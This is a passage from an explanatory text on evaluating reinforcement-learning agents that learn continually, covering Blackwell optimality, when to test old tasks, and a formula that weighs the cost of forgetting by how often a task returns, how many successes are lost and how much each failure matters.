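Kumar and colleagues suspect that this won't matter much when memory is limited. The second agent needs at least 10,000 internal states to count the steps in the bad stretch, and it can never use them again. If more memory always improves performance, a designer could put those states to better use, so the second agent can't be the best possible one. That argument is reasonable for the best agent, but in practice designers compare imperfect ones, and a second criterion that counts early rewards helps them do that. The monograph mentions one such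 criterion, Blackwell optimality, which requires a policy to be the best for every discount factor close enough to 1.

### When to test old tasks

Average reward is enough to judge an agent if the trial repeats every important task many times, about as often as the agent will meet it in use. The rewards must also reflect how much harm each failure does, and the agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. A program that recommends films could meet these conditions, because most tastes come up often and a bad suggestion does little harm. Testing it on tastes that have permanently disappeared would penalise it for forgetting something nobody needs.

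The designer should test old tasks directly if they might return but are rare or missing in the trial, if a failure could be irreversible, or if nobody knows which conditions the agent will face.

Old tasks don't all deserve equal weight in the result. The break-even calculation extends to any number of them:

cost of forgetting per episode = Σ_j f_j · c_j · v_j

Here f_j is how often task j returns, c_j is the number of successes the agent loses on each return, and v_j is how much each failure matters. Kumar and colleagues argue that f_j is zero for many of the tasks in a standard test. For an emergency, f_j is small but v_j may be enormous. An experimenter can estimate c_j without waiting for the task to return, by retesting the agent and timing how fast it relearns. Because f_j and v_j depend on where the agent will work, a study that reports losses task by task lets readers apply their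 own values.
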